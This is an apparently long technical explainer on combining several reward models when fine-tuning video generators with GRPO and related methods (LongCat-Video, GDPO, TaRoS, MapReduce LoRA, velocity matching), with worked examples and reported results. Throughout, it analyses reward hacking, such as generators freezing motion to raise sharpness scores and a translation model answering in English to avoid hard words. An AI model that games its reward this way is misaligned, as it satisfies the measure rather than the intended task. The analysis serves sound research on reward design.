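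The text-alignment reward also starts from VideoReward and Meituan's annotations, but it keeps the video in color because prompts often mention colors. Whether a car is red, for example, can't be checked in grayscale.

Equal weights therefore give half of the total weight to HPSv3, which cannot measure movement.

### From scores to an update

Each update uses 64 prompts and four videos per prompt. The four videos for a prompt start from the same noise. The sampler takes 16 steps and adds fresh noise at only one, chosen at random from the first six. The other steps are deterministic, so any difference in reward among the four videos must come from that step, and only that step gets credit for it.

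Early steps settle a video's overall structure, so this scheme mostly compares different layouts and movements. The four videos also share their starting noise, so if it leads to a nearly still scene, all four may be nearly still and their motion rewards may differ little.

For video $i$ in a group, the advantage on reward $k$ and the total advantage are

$$A_k^i = \frac{R_k^i - \mu_k}{\sigma_{\max,k}}, \qquad A^i = \sum_k w_k\,A_k^i$$

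Here $R_k^i$ is the score, $\mu_k$ is the group's mean and $w_k$ is the weight. The divisor $\sigma_{\max,k}$ is the largest standard deviation of reward $k$ in any group of the update, whereas ordinary GRPO uses the group's own. Meituan made this change because reward models are imprecise, so tiny differences within a group are often errors. If four videos have motion scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52, their standard deviation is 0.007, and ordinary GRPO would give the best video an advantage of 1.41, as if it were clearly better. If the most varied group in the update has a standard deviation of 0.14, Meituan's formula gives that video 0.07.

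Each reward's divisor is the same for every group in an update, so the total advantage is a weighted sum of the raw scores, with weights $w_k/\sigma_{\max,k}$, minus the group's average of that sum. The weights adjust to the spread of the scores at each update, but because the method still uses a weighted sum, it can still fail to favor compromises like the in-between dog in the earlier example.

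One unusual group can also shift the balance between rewards. If the videos for a single prompt range from motionless to frantic, the motion divisor grows and the motion advantages shrink for the other 63 prompts. If a typical group's spread is 80% of the maximum for sharpness but 20% for motion, sharpness has four times the influence of motion, although both have a weight of 1. Meituan does not report how the spreads compared.

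Finally, Meituan rescales the two parts of the GRPO objective, the policy loss that reinforces above-average videos and the KL penalty. With a step size of $\Delta t$, the gradient of the policy loss contains the factor $\sqrt{\Delta t(1-t)/t}$, and the gradient of the KL penalty contains the same factor squared. Both gradients nearly vanish close to pure noise, but the KL gradient shrinks faster. For equal step sizes, the policy gradient is 4.4 times weaker at $t = 0.95$ than at $t = 0.5$, while the KL gradient is 19 times weaker. Flow-DPO with a fading β had a similar imbalance, and its videos showed severe reward hacking.

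Meituan divides each part by its own factor, which leaves

$$\nabla L_{\text{policy}} = -\tfrac{3}{2}\,A^i\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla v_\theta, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{KL}} = \tfrac{9}{4}\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}})\cdot\nabla v_\theta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that the sampler added. Neither gradient now depends on the noise level or the step size. This matters for LongCat-Video because it explores only at high noise. Its training setup shifts the sampling steps toward noise by a factor of 12, and under the usual formula for such a shift all six candidate steps lie above $t = 0.95$. The KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.0003, and training ran for about 500 updates on LoRA weights.

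### Why the rewards need separate scaling

Reward models use different scales, so one model's scores may differ by several points while another's differ by a few tenths. In the following invented group, a frame-quality reward ranges from 8 to 12 and a motion reward from 0.2 to 0.8. For simplicity, the example uses the group's own standard deviations.

| Video | Frame quality | Motion | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalizing first |
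|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog stands still | 12 | 0.2 | **1.40** | 0.24 |
| Dog shifts its weight | 10 | 0.3 | −0.17 | −0.78 |
| Dog trots | 10 | 0.7 | 0.17 | **0.78** |
| Dog runs, with blur | 8 | 0.8 | −1.40 | −0.24 |

When the raw scores are added before normalization, the ranking nearly matches the order in the frame-quality column, and training pushes hardest toward the still dog and away from the running one. When each reward is normalized before adding, the trotting dog ranks first because it moves a lot and looks no worse than average. The running dog still ranks below the still one because its extra motion does not quite make up for its blur.

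*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly each reward influences the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and developers add them before normalizing, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training. Normalizing each reward before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

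The same researchers showed the effect in English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Separate normalization raised readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A language model judge preferred these translations to the untuned model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

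Adding the rewards before normalizing them causes another problem, even when they have the same range. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two outputs per prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Suppose the first output earns neither reward, while the second earns one in case A and both in case B.

| | Totals | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalizing first |
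|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Case B | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Adding first treats both cases alike, because dividing by the standard deviation of the total removes the size of the gap. Normalizing first keeps the difference, since in case B each reward contributes 0.71 and the contributions add up. The values are 0.71 rather than 1 because GDPO uses the sample standard deviation, which is noticeably larger than the population standard deviation in small groups. GDPO then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

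The GDPO paper also describes three outputs that all have a total reward of 1, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. Every output gets an advantage of zero if the rewards are added before normalizing. Normalizing each reward first gives nonzero advantages, but those for one reward are the exact opposites of those for the other, so they cancel when summed. Separate normalization therefore cannot resolve a direct conflict between rewards. If sharpness and motion rank a group of videos in opposite orders with matching gaps, equal weights produce no update.

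GDPO computes its divisor separately for each group, so it still loses the size of a gap on any single reward. Meituan's shared divisor preserves that size and also distinguishes case A from case B.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO only on language models, where it did modestly better than summing the rewards before normalizing. On a small Qwen model trained to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. Summing first but skipping the division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers. LongCat-Video's developers did not compare the two orders, so the support for normalizing each reward separately in video comes from the arithmetic and these text results.

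### Do the rewards restrain one another?

Meituan argues that several rewards regularize one another, because a trick that raises one tends to lower another. In its main example, training with HPSv3 alone pushes the generator toward static videos, and the motion reward counteracts this while HPSv3 continues to improve visual quality.

The evidence consists of reward curves and sample frames. Meituan cites the curves, which come from the run with all four rewards, as showing balanced improvement. They cannot rule out reward hacking, because a higher motion score could mean better movement or just steadier clips with less movement. The sample frames illustrate the effects of training on a single reward. They are a useful warning about HPSv3, but a few chosen examples do not show how often videos freeze or how much motion the full set of rewards preserves.

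The report doesn't measure optical flow or Dynamic Degree before and after tuning, and it has no run that removes only the motion reward. Its two ablations of the training method test the rescaled losses and the largest-standard-deviation rule. The appendix adds derivations, settings and the comparison of grayscale with color, but no measured ablation of motion.

If LongCat-Video did keep its motion, other parts of the recipe could also explain it. The KL penalty, the LoRA weights and the short training run all limit how far the generator can drift. Meituan also filtered nearly motionless clips out of its data, which may have given the generator more movement to begin with. If one of the rewards did preserve the motion, it might have been text alignment, since a video of a still dog does not match a prompt about a running one.

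The human ratings do not settle the matter, because they compare LongCat-Video with other companies' generators and not with its own untuned version. For text-to-video, raters preferred its motion quality to that of Wan2.2, a leading open model at the time. For image-to-video, it had the highest visual quality of four generators (3.27 out of 5) but the lowest motion quality (3.59, compared with 3.80 for the leader, Hailuo-02). The image-to-video result would fit visual rewards having outweighed motion, but the differences could equally come from pretraining, and the GRPO stage used only text-to-video prompts.

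There is also a reason to doubt that equal weights give motion an equal say. The two HPSv3 rewards come from the same network and probably agree often, so they reinforce each other. Ichihara and colleagues give a formula for this as well. For $K$ separately normalized rewards, the correlation between reward $i$ and the total advantage is

$$\frac{1+Z_i}{\sqrt{K+Y}}$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of reward $i$'s correlations with the other rewards, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_i$. With four unrelated rewards, every correlation is 0.5. Now suppose that the two HPSv3 rewards correlate at 0.8 with each other and at −0.3 with motion, while text alignment is unrelated to the rest. Each HPSv3 reward then correlates at 0.72 with the total advantage, and motion at only 0.19. These inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that each group uses its own standard deviation, so it only approximates LongCat-Video's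 case. Still, it shows how a motion reward can have a quarter of the weight and much less than a quarter of the influence.

The motion reward must also fall when movement disappears, or it can't act as a restraint. A later comparison on Wan2.1 found that a motion-quality reward did not keep videos moving. Meituan's reward may be stricter than the original VideoReward, since the company's instructions for human evaluation list prolonged stillness as a motion fault. But Meituan does not say whether the annotators who labeled the reward model's training data followed the same rule.

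### Systems with four and six rewards

*A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tunes an internal generator with a different set of four rewards: the beauty of the whole video, the beauty of single frames, motion quality and text alignment. The motion reward covers realism, smoothness and coherence, so it does not directly reward more movement. The paper also drops the KL penalty, so training depends more on the balance between the rewards.

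LongCat-Video describes balancing the rewards as a central difficulty. Too much weight on text alignment could make videos look less natural, while too much on motion quality or beauty could produce attractive videos that fit the prompt less well. The team tuned the weights so that no reward dominated, with the best visual quality as the primary goal, but published neither the values nor the results of other settings. The paper's advantage formula normalizes a single reward within each group, and the paper does not specify whether the four scores were first put on a common scale.

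This stage of training improved overall quality by 31% in a human comparison. The gains were large for visual and motion quality but modest for text alignment, and the researchers attribute the modest gain to an inaccurate alignment reward. They define motion quality in the evaluation as coherence, smoothness and plausibility, so a gain there does not show that the amount of motion did not fall. It is also unclear whether a motion reward contributed, because the method section lists one but the experiments section gives the four metrics as video aesthetics, image aesthetics, text-video alignment and text-image alignment.

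The robotics-oriented generator LingBot-Video, which *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* introduced in July 2026, extends Meituan's recipe more directly. It keeps the idea of drawing several statistics from HPSv3's frame scores and adds five other rewards:

- **Text alignment:** a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks each action in the caption against the part of the video where it should happen.
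- **Amount of motion:** the same model rates movement from 1 to 5.
- **Speed:** a separate estimator penalizes movement that looks like slow motion at normal playback speed.
- **Human bodies:** a model trained on real and generated videos looks for extra limbs, distorted faces and similar faults.
- **Physics:** an evaluator checks that objects persist, do not pass through each other and end up where the caption says they should.

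LongCat-Video rewards the amount and the speed of motion separately. A smooth but motionless clip scores badly on amount, and a generator that slows down difficult movement to avoid it loses points on speed. LongCat-Video measures the amount of motion with a vision-language model instead of optical flow in order to reward meaningful movement by the subject. The body and physics rewards may favor less motion, since the generator has fewer chances to draw a bad hand when a person barely moves. The physics reward partly corrects for this because it also depends on whether the task in the caption was completed.

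LingBot-Video normalizes each reward within its group, as GDPO does, and then takes a weighted sum. This works poorly with a coarse five-point scale. If three of four clips score 1 for motion and the last scores 2, the last gets an advantage of 1.73 on that reward, the same as if it had scored 5.

LingBot-Video's GRPO stage also has no KL penalty, and it trains all of the model's parameters. A later stage trains on real videos to counter reward hacking. The developers show sample videos from before and after tuning, in which hands, written text and object shapes improve. They do not report how removing one of the six rewards affects motion, or what weight each reward has.

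Publishing the reward weights would help others reproduce these systems, but a larger weight does not always give a reward more priority. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to solve math problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, so the model learned that first and its accuracy initially dropped. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

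Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Sharpness and motion may be related in a similar way, because a model can probably sharpen a clip more easily by reducing its motion than by learning to draw fast movement cleanly. If so, moderate changes to the weights may not bring the motion back, and a developer might do better to reward sharpness only in clips that move enough.

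## Alternatives to fixed weights in TaRoS and MapReduce LoRA

Even with carefully chosen fixed weights, a weighted sum of two rewards can rank every compromise between them below the extremes, and each set of weights gives only one balance. TaRoS changes the reward weights while the generator trains. MapReduce LoRA trains a separate LoRA adapter for each reward and averages the adapters.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

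Suppose a generator can make three clips of the dog on the beach, and each is scored only on sharpness and motion. The scores are invented.

| Clip | Sharpness | Motion | Total, weights 0.7 / 0.3 | Total, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 / 0.7 | Larger shortfall from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.66** | **0.50** | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Trotting | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** |
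| Running | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.34 | **0.50** | **0.66** | 0.80 |

Neither of the other clips beats the trotting dog on both scores, so it lies on the Pareto front. But like the in-between dog in the earlier example, it never ranks first, because its total is always 0.45 while the better of the other two always has at least 0.50. On a graph of sharpness against motion, the three clips form a curve that bends inward, toward zero. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) explains that a weighted sum finds only the extreme solutions on such a front. More generally, *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on structural design, states that each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights if the set of achievable scores is convex, meaning roughly that it has no dents. Otherwise, weighted sums may miss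 parts of the front.

If the trotting dog scored 0.60 on both, the front would bulge outward, and the trotting dog would win whenever sharpness had between 37.5% and 62.5% of the weight. Even then, each setting of the weights has only one winner, and a developer who wants a different balance has to retrain the model.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can reach the whole front if a system may choose its actions at random, but not if it must always choose the same one. In the example, a generator makes many clips, so it could make the still clip half the time and the running clip half the time. It would then average 0.50 on both scores, which is higher than the trotting clip scores on either, but no viewer would ever get the trotting clip. The weights also give little control over the mixture, because at equal weights every mixture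 of still and running clips has the same total, and any other weights favor one extreme.

A KL penalty softens this. If the reference model makes the three clips equally often, then with equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal model still makes the trotting dog 23% of the time. With the same weights and $\beta = 0.01$ the share is 0.3%, so the compromise survives here because of the penalty, not the weights.

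One alternative to the sum is Tchebycheff scalarization, which judges a model by its worst shortfall. It minimizes

$$\max_i\ \lambda_i\,\big(V_i^* + \iota - V_i\big)$$

where $V_i$ is the model's average score on reward $i$, $V_i^*$ is the best achievable score, $\lambda_i$ is the weight and $\iota$ is a small positive constant. The last column of the table shows the idea: with equal weights, the trotting dog wins because it falls short by only 0.45 on either score. Qiu and colleagues prove that this method can reach every point on the front, including where it bends inward.

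*ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson et al., 2026) addresses the other limit by making the weights an input to the generator. Training draws new weights for each group of samples, so a user can later set the balance without retraining. In a test on still images that traded photorealism against a sketched look, a linear sum and smoothed Tchebycheff scalarization reached similar fronts, so the inward bend did not matter much for that pair of rewards, at least. The video test, on the generator LTX-2, traded photorealism against an animated style, so it does not show whether a slider could trade sharpness against movement.

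### Recalculating the weights from the advantages

*TeleBoost* (2026), a framework for tuning video generators, calculates the weights during training. It chooses the nonnegative weights $c_i$, adding up to one, that minimize

$$\Big\|\sum_i c_i A_i\Big\|^2$$

where $A_i$ lists the sampled videos' advantages on reward $i$. The idea comes from methods that balance the gradients of several objectives. Using advantages instead avoids storing a separate gradient of the whole generator for each reward.

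With two separately normalized rewards, TeleBoost's rule gives equal weights. It becomes useful when several rewards overlap. In the earlier invented example of four rewards, two of them from HPSv3, motion's correlation with the total advantage was only 0.19 under equal weights. TeleBoost's rule would raise motion's weight from 25% to 36%, and each of the four rewards would then have a correlation of 0.49 with the total. This corrects the double counting of picture quality, but it doesn't let a developer decide that motion should matter more than the rest.

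### How TaRoS raises and lowers the weights

TaRoS (Target-Robust Reward Signaling) adjusts the reward weights as the generator progresses. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) first called the method Self-Paced GRPO in *Growing with the Generator* and renamed it in a later version. They describe two ways a combined reward fails once a generator trains on it.

The first is a shortcut, in which the generator raises the total through the easier parts while another part gets worse. The second is saturation. As the generator improves, all the videos in a group may get nearly the same score for a quality such as sharpness, and GRPO then mostly reinforces noise. In Li and colleagues' training curves, VideoReward's scores saturated and then fluctuated or drifted down. A larger reward model delayed saturation but did not prevent it.

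TaRoS groups the reward into three stages. The first covers visual quality, the second adds temporal consistency, and the third adds fit to the prompt. TaRoS argues for this order on the grounds that people can judge movement and meaning reliably only once the frames are clear. The main reward model is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model that scores videos according to written instructions.

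Li and colleagues chose Qwen over VideoReward after scoring 2,000 real videos on many subjects. The standard deviation of VideoReward's average scores across subjects was 56% of the mean, compared with 3.4% for Qwen. This suggests that VideoReward favors certain content, which a generator could exploit. Low variation is not enough to make a good reward model, though, since a model that gave every video 8 out of 10 would have no variation but couldn't tell good videos from bad ones.

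In the first version of the method, the reward of video $i$ is a weighted sum of its scores $r_j^i$, with weights

$$w_j = \frac{e^{\alpha g_j}}{\sum_\ell e^{\alpha g_\ell}}, \qquad g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,\big[S(\mathbf r_{j-1}) - S(\mathbf r_j)\big]$$

Here $\bar r_j$ is the group's average score on part $j$, $\tau_j$ is a threshold and $h$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The first term acts as a gate that opens as the generator becomes competent at part $j$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weights shift, and $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty here, sets the influence of saturation. The saturation measure is the Hoyer index of the group's $G$ scores:

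$$S(\mathbf r) = \frac{\sqrt G - \|\mathbf r\|_1/\|\mathbf r\|_2}{\sqrt G - 1}$$

where $\|\mathbf r\|_1$ is the sum of the scores and $\|\mathbf r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The second term of $g_j$ should reduce the weight of a saturated part and pass it to the next one. Li and colleagues write that a high index means most videos have similar scores, but the formula gives the opposite. Four scores of 0.9 have an index of 0, while a single 0.9 among three zeros has an index of 1. As printed, the second term therefore slightly raises the weight of a saturated part. The code used in the experiments may do what the text describes, but a developer working from the formula would have to reverse the sign. The effect would also be small, because even scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have an index of only 0.02.

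### TaRoS compared with DanceGRPO

The main comparison is with DanceGRPO, an earlier system that applies GRPO to video with a fixed reward. The table gives results for Wan2.1-1.3B with two and three reward dimensions. LAION is a separate model that rates how attractive the frames look. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Wan2.1-1.3B | VQ | MQ | TA | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3.448 | 0.291 | −1.914 | 5.224 |
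| DanceGRPO, two dimensions | 3.493 | 0.297 | −1.409 | 5.233 |
| TaRoS, two dimensions | 3.499 | 0.317 | −1.312 | 5.261 |
| DanceGRPO, three dimensions | 3.412 | 0.302 | −1.172 | 5.246 |
| TaRoS, three dimensions | 3.501 | 0.309 | −0.711 | 5.252 |

With three dimensions, DanceGRPO improved MQ and TA but lowered VQ below its starting point, which fits the shortcut explanation. TaRoS improved all three. Its clearest advantage is in TA, while its lead on MQ is only 0.007, much less than the effect of its settings. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced MQ from 0.36 to 0.28, slightly below the untuned model. Varying the thresholds from 0.60 to 0.80 gave MQ scores between 0.29 and 0.31. Li and colleagues call the method robust to these settings, which is fair for VQ but not for MQ.

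The first version of the paper also reports VBench's Dynamic Degree for Wan2.1-1.3B. It was 56.94 before tuning, 58.33 with DanceGRPO, 58.33 with the new method and the large Qwen model, and 55.56 with a smaller Qwen model. These percentages correspond to 41, 42, 42 and 40 out of 72, so each tuned model probably differs from the pre-tuning score by one video. Neither approach caused motion collapse in this test, which lasted 150 steps for the new method. Because the fixed reward didn't reduce motion, the test isn't evidence that changing the weights prevents motion loss. The two systems also used different reward models, VideoReward for DanceGRPO and Qwen for the new method.

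On HunyuanVideo, TaRoS raised background consistency from 96.45 to 96.85 and the temporal flickering score, where higher means steadier, from 99.12 to 99.43. Motion smoothness also rose. All three would also rise if the videos became stiller, and the comparison omits Dynamic Degree. A study with 65 raters was more encouraging. In it, 48% of responses preferred the tuned model's motion to the original Wan's, 19% preferred the original's, and the rest reported little difference. The study did not include DanceGRPO, so the gain could come from GRPO in general.

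Instead of fixed weights, TaRoS requires a developer to choose the rewards, their order, and values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the thresholds. Li and colleagues set the two thresholds by experiment, at 0.75 and 0.75 for the small Wan model, 0.75 and 0.73 for the 14B model, and 0.70 and 0.68 for HunyuanVideo. None of the three stages directly rewards the amount of movement. The first favors sharp still clips and the second doesn't clearly penalize them, so a generator could lose motion before fit to the prompt gains much weight.

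### Rewarded soups merge once

Instead of adding rewards, a developer can add models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one pretrained network and train a separate copy, or expert, on each reward. They then average the experts' parameters $\theta_i$:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The merge coefficients $\lambda_i$ set the balance between rewards after training. With two rewards, a developer runs training twice and can then try any number of balances by generating samples. Training on weighted sums requires a new run for each balance.

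Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually gives a useless network, but it works here if the experts stay close to their shared starting point. Rame and colleagues assume that, on every reward, the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the experts' scores. If so, the merged models lie on or above the straight line between the experts, and the front they trace doesn't bend inward. They also assume that no other model reachable by the same training would beat the merged ones on every reward.

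Both assumptions held up fairly well. When a language model summarized news under two rewards, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy, merging produced a front close to that of several models trained on weighted sums. Merging left an area of 0.367 uncovered, compared with 0.340 for the weighted-sum models, where lower is better. On Reddit posts, merging was slightly ahead, scoring 1.176 to the weighted-sum models' 1.186. It also did better for an image generator with two aesthetic rewards, but slightly worse for a simulated walking robot. Rame and colleagues' proof that merging is nearly optimal covers only a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and they caution that a generator can still exploit faulty rewards.

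### MapReduce LoRA merges repeatedly

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MapReduce LoRA*, turn this single merge into a cycle:

1. Freeze the base model and train one LoRA per reward with GRPO, in parallel.
2. Average the LoRAs, with equal coefficients unless the developer chooses others.
3. Add the average permanently to the base model.
4. Reset the LoRAs and train them again from the merged model.

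Each expert therefore trains only briefly on its own reward before the merge pulls it back toward the others. The merged model also becomes the new reference model, so any KL penalty measures drift since the last merge rather than since the start of tuning.

In the paper's theory, each round of training looks for the parameters that maximize one reward $f_i$ minus a penalty for distance from the last merged model $\theta^k$, and the merge averages the results:

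$$\theta_i^k = \arg\max_\theta \Big(f_i(\theta) - \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\theta - \theta^k\|^2\Big), \qquad \theta^{k+1} = \frac1n\sum_i \theta_i^k$$

A larger $\eta$ lets the experts move further between merges. MapReduce LoRA aims to maximize the average reward, so it has the same objective as a sum with equal weights and differs only in how it optimizes that objective.

An invented one-parameter example shows why merging frequency matters. One reward, $-\tfrac12\theta^2$, peaks at 0. The other, $-\tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$, peaks at 1 and is nine times as steep. Their average peaks at 0.9. Training each expert to its own peak and merging once gives 0.5. Repeated merging settles at 0.64 with $\eta = 1$, 0.84 with $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.89 with $\eta = 0.01$. In this example, repeated merging only approaches the optimum of the average reward as the rounds become shorter, whereas Chen and colleagues state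 that it settles there exactly.

In MapReduce LoRA's image experiments, merging ten times instead of once improved object placement by 12%, human-preference scores by 2% and text rendering by 11%, with the total number of training steps held fixed. The paper compares the method with joint training on several rewards, but only for images. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

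| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Objects match prompt | Human-preference score | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.68 | 21.78 | 0.60 |
| Rewarded soup | 0.79 | 22.28 | 0.81 |
| Joint training, one reward per prompt set | 0.91 | 22.07 | 0.94 |
| Joint training, with averaged rewards | 0.67 | 21.83 | 0.64 |
| MapReduce LoRA | 0.90 | 22.55 | 0.92 |

Averaging the rewards barely improved Stable Diffusion. Joint training with a single reward for each set of prompts did slightly better than MapReduce LoRA on objects and text but worse on human preference. On another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, MapReduce LoRA did better than both forms of joint training on all three measures. Averaging the rewards also worked much better on FLUX.1-dev than on Stable Diffusion, scoring 0.88 for objects and 0.95 for text.

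### The video test of MapReduce LoRA

For video, Chen and colleagues tuned HunyuanVideo with two of VideoReward's scores, VQ and MQ. They tested each model on 1,024 new prompts, with four videos per prompt.

| HunyuanVideo | VQ | MQ |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3.25 | 0.95 |
| Trained on VQ only | 4.37 | 1.20 |
| Trained on MQ only | 3.80 | 1.66 |
| Merged once (rewarded soup) | 4.13 | 1.43 |
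| Merged twice | 4.52 | 1.67 |
| Merged three times | 4.81 | 1.81 |

The paper reports final gains of 48% in VQ and 90% in MQ. Those percentages mean little because VideoReward's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between its scores matter. Still, the model merged three times beats each single-reward expert on both scores.

The comparison also favors MapReduce LoRA because the experts and the soup in the table come from its first round. They had about 200 training steps per reward, while the final model had about 450, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. The soup gained almost nothing from averaging the parameters. A user who picked one of the two experts at random for each prompt would get an average VQ of 4.09 and the same MQ as the soup, 1.43.

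VQ and MQ hardly conflict in this test, since training on either one alone also raised the other. That makes it a poor test of a method for conflicting rewards. The overlap fits what VideoReward measures, because a cleaner, steadier clip can score better on both. The results include neither Dynamic Degree nor optical flow, so they don't show whether the videos moved more or less. They also omit TA, which might have revealed missing actions. One published sample is encouraging, though it covers only a single prompt. The untuned generator fails to show the superhero Deadpool walking through a city, and the walk becomes more natural with each merge.

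The developer still has to choose the rewards, the merge coefficients, the number of rounds and the length of each. Adding rewards also requires more training. On Stable Diffusion, reaching similar scores with five rewards took 1.66 times as many steps as with three. In the video test, the coefficients mattered less with each round. After the first round, moving from the VQ expert to the MQ expert raised MQ from 1.20 to 1.66. After the third, it raised MQ only from 1.75 to 1.84 and lowered VQ from 5.03 to 4.59. If both experts have learned to make stiller videos, changing the coefficients probably won't restore the movement, and the developer would need to train another LoRA on a reward for the amount of motion.

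## Three reward mixtures compared on Wan2.1

A video generator trained on rewards for picture quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt can still produce videos that hardly move. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tuned Wan2.1-1.3B with three reward mixtures and measured motion with Dynamic Degree, which was 54.17 before tuning. Training on VideoReward's scores for visual quality (VQ), motion quality (MQ) and fit to the prompt reduced it to 2.78. Replacing VQ with HPSv3 while keeping MQ gave 5.56. Adding a reward that measures optical flow raised Dynamic Degree to 75.00.

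### Velocity matching with rewards

The algorithm in these experiments, reward-based velocity matching (RVM), reuses the velocity error from pretraining. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't need a probability for each sampling step, so it can use ordinary deterministic sampling. The generator makes eight videos per prompt, and the reward models score them. RVM then mixes each finished video with new random noise, as in pretraining, and minimizes

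$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,r_i\,\|v_\theta(x_t^i,t) - v_i\|^2 + \beta\,\|v_\theta(x_t^i,t) - v_{\text{anc}}(x_t^i,t)\|^2\Big]$$

Here $v_i$ is the velocity from video $i$ to the noise. The weight $r_i$ is the video's advantage, computed with the standard deviation over the whole batch instead of the group. A positive weight pulls the network's prediction toward $v_i$, which makes similar videos more likely, and a negative weight pushes the prediction away.

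In the earlier pretraining example, one number in the latent had a velocity of −1.2. Suppose the network now predicts −1.0. RVM moves the prediction toward −1.2 if the video scored above its group's average, and away from −1.2, to −0.9 and beyond, if the video scored below average.

The first term doesn't limit that push, because the error can always grow. The second term is an optional anchor that pulls the prediction toward $v_{\text{anc}}$, such as the frozen pretrained model's predicted velocity. If the anchor's velocity is −1.0, $\beta$ is 1 and the weight is −0.5, the loss for this number is lowest when the prediction is −0.8. With $\beta = 0$, the loss has no minimum.

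By default, RVM tunes video generators without an anchor, so other settings have to limit drift: LoRA weights, a cap on update size, and a short run of 90 iterations with 256 videos each. The run took about 525 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 6,171 for DanceGRPO.

### A reward for movement

The full mixture is a weighted sum:

$$R = 1.5\,\text{TA} + 1.0\,\text{MQ} + 0.1\,H_{\text{general}} + 0.1\,H_{\text{percentile}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{motion}}$$

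The two HPSv3 terms are the same kinds LongCat-Video uses. One scores how the frames look, and the other scores how well they match the caption.

The two HPSv3 terms contribute substantially to the total despite their weights of 0.1, because RVM adds the raw scores before normalizing and HPSv3 uses a wide scale. During tuning, the average HPSv3 score rose from 1.85 to 10.90, while MQ rose from 0.35 to 1.86. If both HPSv3 terms rose by that much, they added about 1.8 to the total and MQ added 1.5. The motion term can add at most 0.7.

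To compute the motion reward, RAFT estimates the optical flow between neighboring frames at eight points in the clip. For each pair of frames, $m_k$ is the average flow of the fastest 5% of pixels. The reward compares it with a threshold $\tau$ that depends on the frame's height $H$ and width $W$:

$$R_{\text{motion}} = \frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\Big(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\Big), \qquad \tau = \frac{6\min(H,W)}{256}$$

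For Wan2.1's frames of 832 by 480 pixels, $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels. At 15 frames per second, an object moving that far each frame would take about five seconds to cross the picture. Faster movement does not increase the reward. The formula does not account for what moves, in which direction, or whether the prompt asked for it.

The next table applies the mixture to two clips with invented scores. In the running-dog clip, the fastest pixels move 9 pixels in four of the eight frame pairs and 15 in the other four. The first four pairs score 0.8 each and the others reach the cap of 1, so the average is 0.9.

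| Reward | Weight | Still dog | Running dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA | 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| MQ | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| HPSv3, general | 0.1 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| HPSv3, percentile | 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Total without motion reward | | **10.50** | 10.00 |
| Motion | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Total with motion reward | | 10.50 | **10.63** |

The motion reward narrowly reverses the ranking. If the still dog had led by more than 0.7 on the other rewards, it would have won no matter how fast the other dog ran.

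VBench's Dynamic Degree relies on almost the same calculation. *Edited Endpoints as Partial Goals for Image-to-Video Generation* (2026) states that a video counts as dynamic if $m_k$ exceeds $\tau$ in about a quarter of the sampled frame pairs. Choi and colleagues therefore trained on a reward very close to their test metric. The rise to 75.00 shows that the generator learned to satisfy the motion reward, but is weak evidence that the movement looks natural. The drops to 2.78 and 5.56 are more informative, because neither of those mixtures rewarded optical flow.

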